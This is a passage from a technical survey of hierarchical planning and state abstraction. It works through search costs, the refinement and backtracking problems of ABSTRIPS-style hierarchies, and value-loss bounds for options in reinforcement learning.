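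Most of the larger saving therefore depends on the rooms being alike. The calculation also leaves out that the robot keeps a separate set of values for each of seven destinations within a room (six doors and the goal). It can update all seven from the same experience, so it doesn't need to explore seven times as much, but it has more to compute and store than the single 90² in the calculation. In simulation, averaged over ten runs, the hierarchical learner reached short routes sooner than the flat one.

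Reuse matters even more in an example from *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (Saxe, Earle and Rosman, 2016). In these decision processes, the agent receives a penalty for pushing the world away from the course it would take by itself. With this penalty, a change of variables makes the equation for each state's value linear, so the agent can blend the solutions of old tasks to solve a new one.

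Saxe and colleagues place N states in a ring and have the agent learn to reach each one. Information about a goal spreads by about one state per pass of the algorithm, so each task takes on the order of N passes and all N tasks take on the order of N². A hierarchy can place a subgoal every log N states, with sparser subgoals at each higher level, so each policy covers only the log N states between neighbouring subgoals. Summed over the levels, passes and storage both fall from about N² to about N log N. For a ring of 1,024 states, that is a drop from roughly a million to ten thousand, ignoring constant factors.

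Saxe and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy loses its advantage when there is only one destination, because the flat method learns a single task in about N passes. The hierarchy helps when many tasks share the same pieces, as when a traveller who knows the way to the station uses that knowledge for every trip.

Road maps are another case in which states recur. Holte, Mkadmi and colleagues, in *Speeding Up Problem Solving by Abstraction*, grouped the nodes of a map of Pittsburgh, found a route between groups and then refined it. This took almost 30 times less search than breadth-first search, and the routes were at most 33% longer than the shortest. The saving is useful but far smaller than the exponential one, and the method loses the guarantee of finding the shortest route.

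Abstraction may save no effort when the planner must find the shortest route. One way to guarantee the shortest route is to solve a relaxed problem, which ignores some constraints, and use the length of its solution as a lower bound to guide the detailed search. Valtorta (2018) shows that computing these bounds by searching a hierarchy of relaxed problems does not, in general, reduce the total effort of finding an optimal solution, because searching the relaxed problems uses up the effort saved in the detailed search. The large savings in the earlier calculations come from treating the upper level's subgoals as fixed.

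### When the agent plans over beliefs

Dynamic programming over states does not help an agent that has to plan over beliefs, and the agent's search tree branches on possible observations as well as actions. *Efficient Planning under Uncertainty with Macro-actions* (He, Brunskill and Roy, 2014) gives the tree's size as (|A| × |Z|)^H, where |A| is the number of actions, |Z| the number of observations and H the horizon. With four actions, two possible observations after each and 24 steps, the tree has about 4.7 × 10²¹ branches.

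Macro-actions shrink the action term but leave the observation term unchanged. Using four macro-actions of six steps each reduces the action term from 4²⁴ to 4⁴ = 256. The agent still receives an observation after every primitive step, so the observation term stays at 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. The product is 4.3 billion, a trillion times smaller than before, but it still grows exponentially with the horizon.

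The observation term shrinks only if the upper level ignores most of what the agent sees. In a layered model, the lower level therefore passes up a summary of each observation sequence. If the upper level distinguishes just two outcomes per macro-action, its tree has (4 × 2)⁴ = 4,096 branches. The detailed search for the next segment has (4 × 2)⁶ = 262,144 branches, and the agent can put off searching later segments until it has made the observations that precede them. The total of 266,240 is far smaller than 4.3 billion, a useful saving provided that the two outcomes contain everything that matters for later choices.

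Other planners limit the observations differently. *MAGIC* (2020) describes a search that branches on every macro-action but only on observations that turn up in a sample of simulated futures. For problems with suitable structure, Ruijie He and colleagues avoid listing observations by using a formula to calculate the whole distribution of beliefs that could follow a macro-action. They used this method to fly a real helicopter that tracked several ground vehicles. As in receding-horizon control, the helicopter carried out only the first step of each chosen macro-action before planning again.

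Liang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Think Fast and Far* that existing planners of this kind tend to do poorly beyond 15 steps, partly because they try every action from every belief they sample. Their planner tries only a sample of macro-actions, which a motion planner generates in microseconds. It also penalizes straying from a reference policy, so it can average over the sampled actions instead of searching for the best one. It solved robot problems that need up to 3,000 steps of lookahead, with higher success rates than the other planners tested. Its plans are near-optimal for the problem with the penalty, whose best plan may differ from that of the original problem.

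### How extra macro-actions can enlarge the search

In the calculations so far, the upper level chooses only among macro-actions. A designer can also add macro-actions to the primitive ones and run a single search over both. The planner can still find any plan it could find with primitive actions alone. But m macro-actions and b primitive actions give b + m options at each choice, so if the macro-actions do not shorten the plan, the search grows from b^d towards (b + m)^d.

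With four primitive actions and a plan of twelve steps, the flat search has 4¹² sequences, about 16.8 million. Adding four macro-actions raises this to 8¹², about 69 billion, if they don't shorten the plan. If they shorten it to eight choices, the search has 8⁸ sequences, exactly as many as the flat search. At six choices it has 262,144, which is 64 times fewer than the flat search. For a plan of d steps with b primitive actions, adding m macro-actions reduces the search only if the new plan has fewer than d × ln b / ln(b + m) choices. Twelve macro-actions would therefore have to cut the same twelve-step plan to fewer than six choices.

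Researchers in automated planning call this the utility problem. Holte and colleagues trace it to redundancy, since the planner can reach the same state through a macro-action or through its individual steps and may examine both. Merging states does not add these duplicate routes.

A macro-action often adds more options than it appears to. *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines* (2020) explains that a macro-action usually has more arguments than the actions it combines. With ten objects, an action with two arguments has up to 100 versions, while a macro-action with four has up to 10,000. *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* (2023), a systematic review, lists larger memory requirements as another drawback.

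*Macro-FF* (2011) measured how macro-actions changed the average computation needed to examine one node of the search in three standard planning problems. When macro-actions were added as ordinary actions, computation per node rose to 6.1 times the original in a warehouse problem called Depots and 7.7 times in a satellite problem, but fell to 0.83 times in a problem about planetary rovers. In Depots, the planner therefore had to examine fewer than a sixth as many nodes to reduce total computation. A second method of supplying the macro-actions kept average computation per node between 1.00 and 1.11 times the original. In *Mining useful Macro-actions in Planning* (2018), macro-actions extracted from earlier plans helped in several domains, including on some problems that the planner had previously failed to solve. The worst result was in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which the planner had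 already solved every problem without macro-actions.

Extra macro-actions are less risky in dynamic programming than in tree search. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) analyses value iteration, which makes repeated passes over all the states, updating each state's value from the values of the states it leads to. The total work is the number of passes times the work per pass, which is proportional to the number of options available in each state. When outcomes are certain, the number of passes equals the number of options that the final plan executes. In the 450-cell grid, adding four six-step options doubles the work per pass. If a 24-step route can use them throughout, the number of passes falls from 24 to 4 and the total work from 43,200 to 14,400. If they are useless, the total work doubles, whereas the tree search above grew four thousandfold.

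In either case somebody has to find good macro-actions first, and the formulas leave out that work. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018) proves that it is NP-hard to choose the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of passes, even when every action's outcome is certain. In practice, designers use rules of thumb. ALPINE, a program from Knoblock's *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (1993), builds a hierarchy for a given problem by leaving out some of the conditions that describe it. Building the hierarchy took 0.3 to 4.5 seconds per problem on the computers of the time, and using it significantly reduced the search in every domain he tested. The result depends on how the designer describes the problem. Holte and colleagues note that ALPINE finds useful abstractions for some descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi and fails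 completely on others.

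## When a coarse plan cannot be carried out

The savings calculated so far depend on the planner being able to keep the choices it made at the upper level. Knoblock's proof that search can grow linearly assumes that the planner never has to revise them. In practice, a coarse plan may turn out to be impossible because of a detail it left out, and the planner then has to go back and find another.

### Refinement in classical planning

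Researchers have studied this problem most closely in classical planning, where a state is a list of facts and every action's outcome is certain. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. ABSTRIPS and its successors rank the preconditions by importance, plan with only the most important ones, and then restore the rest one rank at a time, inserting new actions wherever a restored precondition fails.

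In *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, Yang, Tenenberg and Woods give the example of someone travelling from Toronto to a conference in Sydney. At the top level, the planner ignores the precondition that passengers must be at the airport to board, so the plan can consist of flights alone. When the planner restores this precondition, it has to get the traveller to the airport before the first flight, and might add a taxi ride. If the taxi takes only cash, the next level down keeps the flights and the taxi ride and adds a visit to a cash machine.

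Each gap in a coarse plan is a small search problem, and some have no solution. Suppose the chosen route requires changing planes at an airport where the two flights use different terminals and no shuttle runs between them. The planner has to discard the route and return to the top level for another one. This backtracking between levels wastes any work already done on the first route's details.

### What the guarantees cover

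A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution into a detailed one. The planner then never needs to backtrack between levels. The flight hierarchy would have this property if passengers could change terminals at every airport. In *Computing Abstraction Hierarchies by Numerical Simulation*, Bundy, Giunchiglia and colleagues note that relatively few hierarchies have the property.

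The monotonic property is weaker and guarantees only that any solvable problem has at least one abstract plan that can be refined into a solution without undoing what the plan already achieves. Every ABSTRIPS-style hierarchy has this property, however the designer ranks the preconditions. This is because deleting the steps that served only the dropped preconditions turns a detailed solution into an abstract one, and putting those steps back refines it.

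The monotonic property lets a planner abandon an abstract plan as soon as the missing steps can't be filled in without undoing something the plan achieved. But there is no way to tell in advance which abstract plan will work, so the planner has to keep alternatives. Yang and colleagues therefore put most of the search effort into the most refined plans and a smaller share into more abstract alternatives. With hierarchies that seemed intuitively good, this was far more efficient than breadth-first search.

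Ordered monotonicity is a stricter condition, under which no refinement may change any fact at a higher level. It prevents the planner from undoing earlier work but doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists, so the planner can still backtrack between levels. Bacchus and Yang add that in many cases only a hierarchy with a single level satisfies this condition.

Even when every abstract plan is refinable, the planner may have to backtrack within the detailed level. In *Bridging the Gap Between Refinement and Heuristics in Abstraction*, Bäckström and Jonsson distinguish three degrees of refinability for plans that pass through macro-states. In the weakest case, the plan "terminal, station, city centre" is refinable if some spot in the terminal connects to some spot in the centre, perhaps by a road that bypasses the station. In the middle case, a route through the station exists, but only from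 the right platform. In the strongest case, every spot in one area connects to every spot in the next, so the traveller can't enter an area at the wrong place.

### What backtracking costs

Bacchus and Yang began with experimental results that contradicted the existing theory. In tests with ABSTRIPS and AbTweak, a planner by Yang and colleagues, abstraction made search more efficient only when most abstract solutions were refinable. With other hierarchies, it sometimes made planning slower than it was without abstraction.

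To explain this, they calculated the expected work when a plan at one level is refinable to the next with probability p. Let R be the number of alternative refinements of each plan. As before, each step has b options. Each gap takes k steps to fill, and the hierarchy has n levels, so the finished plan has kⁿ steps. If a solution exists, the expected work is

b^k × (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) + Σ w(j) × D(j), summed over levels j = 1 to n − 1.

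The first term is the work of refining a single plan all the way down without a mistake. The sum adds the dead ends. At level j, the planner explores w(j) of them on average before it finds a plan that works, which is about (1 − p)/p when pR is large. The work of exhausting one dead end is

D(j) = b^k × k^(n−j) × [1 + pRk + (pRk)² + … + (pRk)^(j−1)].

Each further term in the brackets covers the next level down, which has pR times as many plans to examine, each with k times as many gaps.

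With two options per step, a flat planner searches 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sequences for a 16-step plan. Suppose a hierarchical planner handles the same problem with four levels, two steps per gap and 100 alternative refinements of each plan.

| Probability that a plan is refinable | Expected work with the hierarchy | Share of flat search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 3,300 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 29,300 | 45% |
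| 0.5 | 82,500 | 126% |
| 0.01 | 6,100 | 9% |

Even a 1% failure rate multiplies the work by more than 50. When p, the probability that a coarse plan can be refined, is between about 0.26 and 0.72, the hierarchy is worse than no hierarchy. The work falls again when p is very low because bad plans fail almost at once. Bacchus and Yang doubt that this helps in practice, since p must be below about 1/R, and R is usually large.

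Adding levels saves a lot of search when every plan can be refined, but it can increase the work when some cannot. Suppose the same 16-step plan has two levels with four steps per gap, and p and R stay the same. When p = 1, this takes 80 units of work, compared with 60 for four levels. When p = 0.5, it takes 144, compared with 82,500 for four levels. For a fixed number of levels, planning with a hierarchy still takes less work than planning without one once plans are long enough, but Bacchus and Yang found that the problems they could solve were often too short to show this advantage.

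The large numbers in the table depend on failures occurring together. The formula for D(j) gives a dead-end plan the same chance p of being refinable at the next level as any other plan. If failures were independent, as the model otherwise assumes, p would be far too high for a dead end. With p = 0.5 and 100 refinements, a plan that survives one level almost certainly has some refinement that works, so nearly every dead end would fail immediately and the expected work would be about 116 instead of 82,500. Backtracking takes a prohibitive amount of work when all the refinements of a plan fail for the same reason and the planner discovers this only several levels down.

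One of Bacchus and Yang's test problems has this structure. The task is to print a file in an office where most of the computers and printers are out of reach of a power outlet. ALPINE's hierarchy leaves plugging the machines in until last. The planner can therefore choose a computer, plan how to load the file and switch the machine on, and only then find that the cable is too short. Finding another way to load the file won't help, because every plan that uses that computer fails.

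### Choosing a hierarchy automatically

ALPINE, Knoblock's program for building hierarchies, produces rankings that satisfy ordered monotonicity. It gives all the effects of an action the same rank and never ranks a precondition above the effects of its action. An action that the planner inserts later to achieve a low-ranked fact therefore can't disturb a high-ranked one. Knoblock (1994) reports that ALPINE's hierarchies reduced search and led to shorter solutions than planning without abstraction. Knoblock (1993) also found, in *Empirical results*, that they performed considerably better than those of ABSTRIPS in the original domain of STRIPS, an early robot planner.

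ALPINE often leaves part of the ranking open. In a problem where a robot moves boxes between rooms, it ranks a box's location highest but allows any order for three other facts: whether a door is open, whether the box is attached to the robot, and whether the box is loaded. The order matters when some doors are locked. If doors come last, the planner works out how to attach or load a box for a route that the robot can't take.

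HIGHPOINT, Bacchus and Yang's program, starts from ALPINE's partial ranking and estimates how likely a plan at one level is to be refined at the next. It generates random pairs of actions that could follow each other in an abstract plan, then counts how often a planner can fill the gap between them within a time limit. If the estimate for two levels is too low in either order, HIGHPOINT merges them. It arranges the remaining levels so that the probability rises towards the bottom, so a plan that fails is likely to do so before the planner has put much work into it. In the box problem, this moves the doors to just below the location of the box.

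Bacchus and Yang compared HIGHPOINT with ALPINE on problems where many plans could not be refined. Planning with HIGHPOINT's hierarchy was almost twice as fast as with ALPINE's in the box problem, more than three times as fast in the printing problem and about four times as fast in a problem of flying cargo through several airports. HIGHPOINT achieved the cargo gain, the largest of the three, by merging the airport and terminal levels, which left effectively a single level instead of a hierarchy. It merged them because few airports could move cargo between terminals.

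Bundy and colleagues independently tested ALPINE and HIGHPOINT and found a smaller difference in the box problem. They ran 120 problems with two doors locked at a time. The planner exceeded its search limit on nine problems with ALPINE's hierarchy and on eight with HIGHPOINT's. For eight-step plans, planning time averaged 39 seconds with ALPINE's hierarchy and 29 seconds with HIGHPOINT's. The difference came entirely from a few problems on which the planner backtracked extensively. When every door was openable, both programs built the same hierarchy and the planner never backtracked.

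HIGHPOINT also takes time to compute its estimates. It needed 22 seconds to build a hierarchy for the box problem with openable doors, compared with 0.01 seconds for ALPINE. Bacchus and Yang found that the planner made up such extra time after a few problems, or within a single problem if the plan was long.

Bundy and colleagues' program, RESISTOR, ranks facts by difficulty, using a quick calculation modelled on electrical resistance. It adds up the difficulties of an action's preconditions, as with resistors in series, and lowers a fact's difficulty when there are several ways to establish it, as with resistors in parallel. It starts every fact at a difficulty of 1, which stands for finding it already true, and repeats the calculation until the values settle.

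A workshop problem shows how this can help. The task is to shape, drill and paint an object from stock, but only steel objects can be painted, and only one of the 100 to 200 objects in stock is steel. Shaping and drilling each have one precondition, that the object exists, so RESISTOR gives "shaped" and "drilled" a difficulty of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. Painting also requires steel, so "painted" gets 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67 and a higher rank, and the planner chooses an object it can paint before it plans the shaping and drilling. ALPINE ranks painting last, so the planner repeatedly picks an object, plans the shaping and drilling, and then has to backtrack because the object can't be painted. HIGHPOINT avoids this by merging all three facts into one level. RESISTOR's hierarchy led to less backtracking than ALPINE's and performed significantly better than HIGHPOINT's single level.

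However, RESISTOR's calculation uses only the action definitions, so in the box problem it produces the same ranking whether or not the doors are locked. That ranking happened to suit locked doors, but the method doesn't ensure that. HIGHPOINT measures how often refinement succeeds, but its hierarchies can still cause backtracking. In *Abstracting Abstraction in Search with Applications to Planning*, Bäckström and Jonsson conclude that few methods, if any, guarantee that abstraction will save time overall.

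Refinement was once the dominant approach in classical planning. Remedies for its problems were partly successful, but most researchers now use abstract solutions only to guide a detailed search. Choosing a suitable abstraction is still a problem in robotics. In *Reasoning over Hierarchical Abstractions for Long-Horizon Planning in Robotics*, Bradley writes that the abstractions robots can build often fit their planning problems poorly.

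### When refinement succeeds but the plan is far too long

Avoiding backtracking doesn't guarantee a short plan. In 1995, Bäckström and Jonsson showed that ALPINE's method can produce solutions exponentially longer than the shortest one. Writing out such a plan takes exponential time, so planning with the hierarchy can be exponentially slower than a flat search that finds the short solution.

This can happen because the abstract level doesn't show how many steps it will take to satisfy a dropped precondition. Suppose a robot can open a box with a key that lies on the table or with a lever that works only after the robot has moved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi to another peg. If the abstract level drops the preconditions for using the key and the lever, both plans have one step, and the planner may choose either. Refining the key plan adds one action, picking up the key, while refining the lever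 plan adds 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, or about twelve days at one move per second.

Both plans are refinable, so the hierarchy has the downward refinement property and a planner that picks the lever has no reason to backtrack. If each disk has its own level, as in the earlier Tower of Hanoi example, every gap is also short, so a test of individual gaps, like HIGHPOINT's, would not detect a problem. The example violates Knoblock's assumption that the finished plan is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest. The planner's work still grows only linearly with the length of the plan it produces, but that plan has more than a million steps when two would be enough.

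## How much reward abstraction can lose

Even when refinement succeeds, a plan can be poor because the upper level has no macro-action for the better route. Suppose two doors connect two rooms, and the upper level's only macro-action for getting from one room to the other uses the north door. The start and the goal are each 2 steps from the south door and 8 from the north door. The planner refines this macro-action into a plan of 8 + 8 = 16 steps, although going through the south door would take 2 + 2 = 4.

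Adding a second macro-action that uses the south door removes the loss. The upper level can then compare 16 steps with 4, provided its model predicts how long each macro-action takes from the agent's position. But it also has two options per choice, so a route through eleven rooms in a row, with two doors between neighbours, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible upper-level sequences instead of 1.

### Defining value loss

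Value loss is the reward given up by using the best plan available under an abstraction instead of the best plan overall. If each step reduces the reward by one unit, the value loss in the two-room example is 12 with only the north door and zero with both doors.

Most of the theory discounts future rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full amount, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the 4-step route is worth 0.81 and the 16-step route 0.44, a loss of 0.37.

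Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value loss of a state abstraction φ and a set of options O as

L(φ, O) = min over π of max over s of [ V*(s) − V^π(s) ].

V*(s) is the expected discounted reward from the detailed state s under the best policy overall, and V^π(s) is the same quantity under a policy π that assigns one option to each macro-state. The maximum is the loss from the starting state where π does worst, and the minimum is that loss for the π whose worst case is least bad. A hierarchy therefore has a large value loss if even the best such π does badly from one corner of a room, however rarely the agent starts there.

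The definition doesn't work for every set of options. If two options can both be running in the same state, the agent's next action depends on which one it started, so the state has no single value. Abel therefore considers only options that can start anywhere in one macro-state and stop as soon as the agent leaves it. Once π assigns an option to each room, every position in a room has exactly one rule for choosing the next action.

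### When each subtask is solved separately

An agent may also fail to find the best policy that its hierarchy can express. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies the hierarchy allows. A policy is recursively optimal if it solves each subtask as well as possible given the subtasks beneath it, without regard to what happens after that subtask ends.

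His example is a robot that starts in a left-hand room and has to reach a goal in the right-hand room, with a reward of −1 per move. The first subtask is to leave the left room, and the second is to reach the goal. The goal is 2 moves from the upper exit and 6 from the lower one. Suppose the robot can leave by the lower exit in 2 moves or by the upper exit in 4. The recursively optimal policy takes the lower exit because that finishes the first subtask sooner, and the journey takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves. The hierarchy also allows the upper route, which would take 4 + 2 = 6 moves, but the policy for the first subtask is optimized without counting the moves that come after it.

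The designer can correct this by giving the first subtask an artificial final reward of −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower one. But these are the total rewards for the rest of the journey, which the agent doesn't know until it has solved the second subtask. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that guesses the values, solves the hierarchy, updates the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the hierarchy repeatedly isn't always faster than solving the flat problem once.

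In his experiments, Dietterich gave desirable endings a final reward of 0 and all others a large penalty, such as −100. He warns that mistakes are easy to make. If the robot can also move west, and the right-room subtask ends either at the goal or on leaving the room, the robot may walk back and forth between the rooms forever.

Dietterich accepts recursive optimality because an agent can reuse a subtask that ignores its context, and because state abstraction depends on this independence. The agent can recover some of the loss by choosing the best primitive action at every step instead of following each subtask to its end. It then needs to learn values for every state at every level, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. Dietterich found this approach worthwhile in many problems.

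An upper level that looks at each option separately can lose far more. In *Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues (2019) study an agent that has to collect n rewards and has a perfect option for reaching each one. If it always goes to the nearest remaining reward, it is guaranteed only 1/n of the best possible total. In their example, one reward lies to the right and the other n − 1 lie close together, slightly further away on the left. The agent goes right first, and by the time it has crossed to the left, discounting has made the other rewards almost worthless.

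Zahavy and colleagues prove that, with n rewards, no deterministic rule for choosing options can guarantee more than 24/n of the best total if it uses only the options' values from the current state and what the agent has already done. For randomised rules, the limit is 8/√n. With 10,000 rewards, these limits are 0.24% and 8%. Each option is optimal for its own reward, so the whole loss comes from the order in which the agent uses the options.

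### Bounds for options tied to macro-states

Abel identifies four conditions under which the value loss has an upper limit. The first three compare the available options with each macro-state's ideal option, which follows the best overall policy until the agent leaves that macro-state. N is the number of detailed states, and RMax is the largest single-step reward.

| Condition | Limit on value loss |
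|---|---|
| Each macro-state has an option worth within ε_Q of the ideal one, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | ε_Q / (1 − γ) |
| Each macro-state has an option whose reward is within ε_R of the ideal one's, and whose discounted probability of ending in each state is within ε_T | (ε_R + N ε_T RMax) / (1 − γ)² |
| Each macro-state has an option whose probability of ending in each state after each number of steps is within τ of the ideal one's (only for tasks with a goal) | τ γ N / (1 − γ)² |
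| The rewards and transitions of detailed states differ from those of the coarse model by at most ε_r and ε_p | 2/(1 − γ) × [ε_r + γ RMax ε_p / (2(1 − γ))] |

The first limit adds up the losses from each choice. The agent loses at most ε_Q each time it chooses an option, and discounting reduces each later loss. If options can last as little as one step, the total is at most ε_Q(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_Q/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 100 ε_Q. If every option the agent starts lasts at least ten steps, the agent makes fewer choices and the limit falls to ε_Q/(1 − γ¹⁰), or about 10.5 ε_Q.

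Abel also proves that the value loss can be at most η only if every detailed state has an available option within η of the ideal one. If one room has no such option, the loss exceeds η even if most other rooms have good options.

The first condition gives the simplest limit, but checking it requires the optimal values, which a planner usually doesn't have. The second uses rewards and ending probabilities, which an agent can estimate by trying its options. Suppose a grid has 450 cells, with γ = 0.99 and RMax = 1, and the options match the ideal rewards exactly, but each ending probability is off by at most 0.0001. The limit is then 450 × 0.0001 / 0.01² = 450. An agent that earned the maximum reward at every step forever would collect only 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so this limit excludes nothing. The second limit is informative only if ε_R/RMax + N ε_T is smaller than 1 − γ, so at long horizons the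 options have to be almost perfect.

The actual loss can be small even when the limit is loose. Abel tested options that meet the first condition in a grid of four rooms, using four learning algorithms and between 100 and a million steps of experience. With one good option per room, all four algorithms found a near-optimal policy even from little experience. With randomly chosen options, learning failed even after a million steps. Adding more options per room involved the same trade-off as adding the south door. The agent had more choices to compare, so it learned a worse policy from the same amount of experience, but more experience made up the difference.

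For a hierarchy of n levels, Abel gives the limit n(κ + ℓ), which rests on two conditions:

- Values are smooth across levels: a policy's value changes by at most κ when the agent calculates it one level higher.
- Each level is rich enough: its policies include one whose value is within ℓ of the best policy from the level below.

With κ = 1 and ℓ = 2, three levels lose at most 9 and six levels at most 18. The number of levels can grow with the logarithm of the plan's length, so the limit on the total loss can grow just as slowly, but only if κ and ℓ stay fixed. They may not, because the limits on the loss from a single level increase with the horizon. Abel considers both conditions likely to hold for well-chosen abstractions but doesn't prove this in general.

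### Planning with a slightly wrong model

These limits concern the best policy that a hierarchy can express. To find it, the planner relies on a coarse model, which is usually somewhat wrong. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how far the value of a fixed policy can differ between two models. If their rewards lie between 0 and 1 and differ by at most ε_R, and their next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_T in total, the error in value is at most

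ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that this counts some errors more than once. An ε_T of 0.01 means that the model puts up to 0.5% of the probability in the wrong place at each step. The usual proof adds another 0.5% every time, so after 200 steps it has misplaced all of the probability, and it continues adding more. But probability that has already gone astray can't go astray again. At least 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, is still in the right place after 200 steps. Keeping track of this share gives

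1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

With γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.01, the error bound falls from 49.5 to 33.1, out of a maximum value of 100. With ε_T = 0.1, it falls from 495, which is meaningless because it exceeds that maximum, to 83.2. No general bound using only these quantities can be tighter, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of models with exactly this error.

A planner that chooses the best policy according to the wrong model can lose up to twice the error, because the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one. With ε_T = 0.01, the loss can reach 66.2. With ε_T = 0.1, twice the error exceeds 100, so the limit is again uninformative.

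The same reasoning improves the second limit in the table above to

RMax / (1 − γ) − (RMax − ε_R) / (1 − γ + (N − 1) ε_T).

For the 450-cell grid, again with ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 0.0001, the results are:

| Discount factor | Largest possible value | Abel's limit | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 450 | 81.8 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 45,000 | 978 |

The new limit never exceeds the largest possible value, but it comes close at long horizons. Much of its size comes from N, because the formula allows an error in each of the 450 cells. If each option can end in only four doorway cells, the same proof holds when only those four are counted. At γ = 0.99, the limit then falls from 81.8 to 3.8.

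*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) gives a similar result for state abstraction in tasks of a fixed length H. Treating merged states as one loses at most H η_R + ½ H² η_P in reward per episode, where η_R is the largest difference in reward between merged states and η_P is the largest total difference in the probabilities of the macro-states they lead to. With identical rewards and η_P = 0.01, the limit is 2 out of a possible 20 for a 20-step task, but 200 out of 200 for a 200-step task. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this limit is tight up to a constant factor, so a better proof couldn't lower the worst-case limit by much.

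### Where in the macro-state the agent starts

A macro-action may work well from one part of a macro-state and badly from another. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur, 2021) gives the example of a robot that can't drive backwards. In a doorway, the robot can drive straight into the next room if it is facing that way, but has to turn round first if it is facing the other way. A coarse model that records only "in the doorway" represents both situations as the same state. The overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) notes the same weakness in graphs of macro-states, which leave out exactly where in a macro-state the agent will land.

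Jothimurugan and colleagues give each subgoal region two values. The lower value assumes every option starts from the worst position in its region, and the upper value assumes the best. The planner chooses the option with the highest lower value. Suppose the next door is between 1 and 10 steps away, depending on where in the room the agent starts. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the end, a route through four such rooms has a lower value of 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.67 and an upper value of 0.99⁴ = 0.96. The gap widens with every room because the calculation assumes the worst or best position each time.

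With M regions, the chosen policy loses at most

[(1 − γ) ε_R + M ε_T] / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ − M ε_T)]

compared with the best use of the same options. Here ε_R and ε_T are the largest gaps between the upper and lower rewards and transition probabilities, the latter discounted for time. In tasks with certain outcomes and a single reward at the goal, the limit also holds against the best policy overall, provided that every route to the goal passes through the chosen regions.

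The limit applies only if M ε_T is less than 1 − γ, which is hard to meet. If γ is 0.99 and an option takes 10 steps from one side of a doorway and 11 from the other, ε_T is already 0.99¹⁰ − 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.009. With nine regions, M ε_T is about 0.081, eight times the threshold of 0.01.

The theory was still useful for design. It favours small regions at bottlenecks, and in simulated mazes of 9 and 16 rooms, the robot earned more reward with regions at doorways than with whole rooms or squares in the middle of rooms. Whole rooms did poorly, probably because an option's result depended too much on where it started. With the central squares, the robot learned quickly but settled on worse routes, probably because it couldn't cut diagonally across rooms. These experiments used a practical algorithm that plans with average values and has no guarantee, because the upper and lower values take too much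 computation in continuous spaces.

Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025), in *Realizable Abstractions*, recover some of the missing detail by letting the coarse model remember the previous macro-state. An agent that came from the kitchen is probably near the kitchen door. Their limit on the loss is

[α(1 − γ̄) + βM] / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄)],

where M is the number of macro-states and γ̄ is the discount factor of the coarse model. The quantities α and β measure how far the options can fall short of the rewards and transitions that the coarse model predicts. The coarse model must also never underestimate what the agent can achieve. With five macro-states, γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9, α = 0 and β = 0.0001, the limit is 50 out of 100. It is the same whether the rooms contain hundreds of cells or billions, since the number of detailed states doesn't appear.

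The limit depends heavily on γ̄, rising from 50 to 500 if γ̄ is 0.99, the same as the detailed model's discount factor. Cipollone and colleagues prove that γ̄ can be smaller only if rewards are sparse and no option can leave a macro-state in one step. Taken literally, the second condition excludes ordinary two-way doors, because an agent that has just come in can step straight back out.

Memory of the previous room also doesn't help when positions near the same entrance are at very different distances from the target. In one grid, the target is 11 steps from one entry point and 21 from another. With γ = 0.95, reaching it is worth 0.57 from the first and 0.34 from the second, so no single value is accurate for both. The learning algorithm can correct overly optimistic rewards, but it can't regroup the states.

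### Learned models and hidden information

All of these limits take the size of the model's errors as given. When an agent learns its model, the errors depend on its data, and planning tends to exploit those errors. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planning inside a learned model as an active search for the model's mistakes. A planner that compares the 1,024 routes through the row of rooms will tend to pick one whose length the model underestimates. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) gives a limit that separates three sources of loss: errors in the estimated values, bias in the model and the finite number of simulated futures. A trained network may also discard details that matter for control.

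Most of the results also assume that the agent can see which state it is in, so it doesn't have to plan over beliefs. *A Covering Framework for Offline POMDPs Learning using Belief Space Metric* (2026) bounds the error from grouping similar beliefs. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds for partially observable problems with infinitely many states, where the loss depends mainly on how likely the agent is to meet histories of observations for which it hasn't learned a good policy. An abstraction over histories can help it generalise to new ones. Neither result shows whether a coarse state keeps the information an agent needs to decide where to look.

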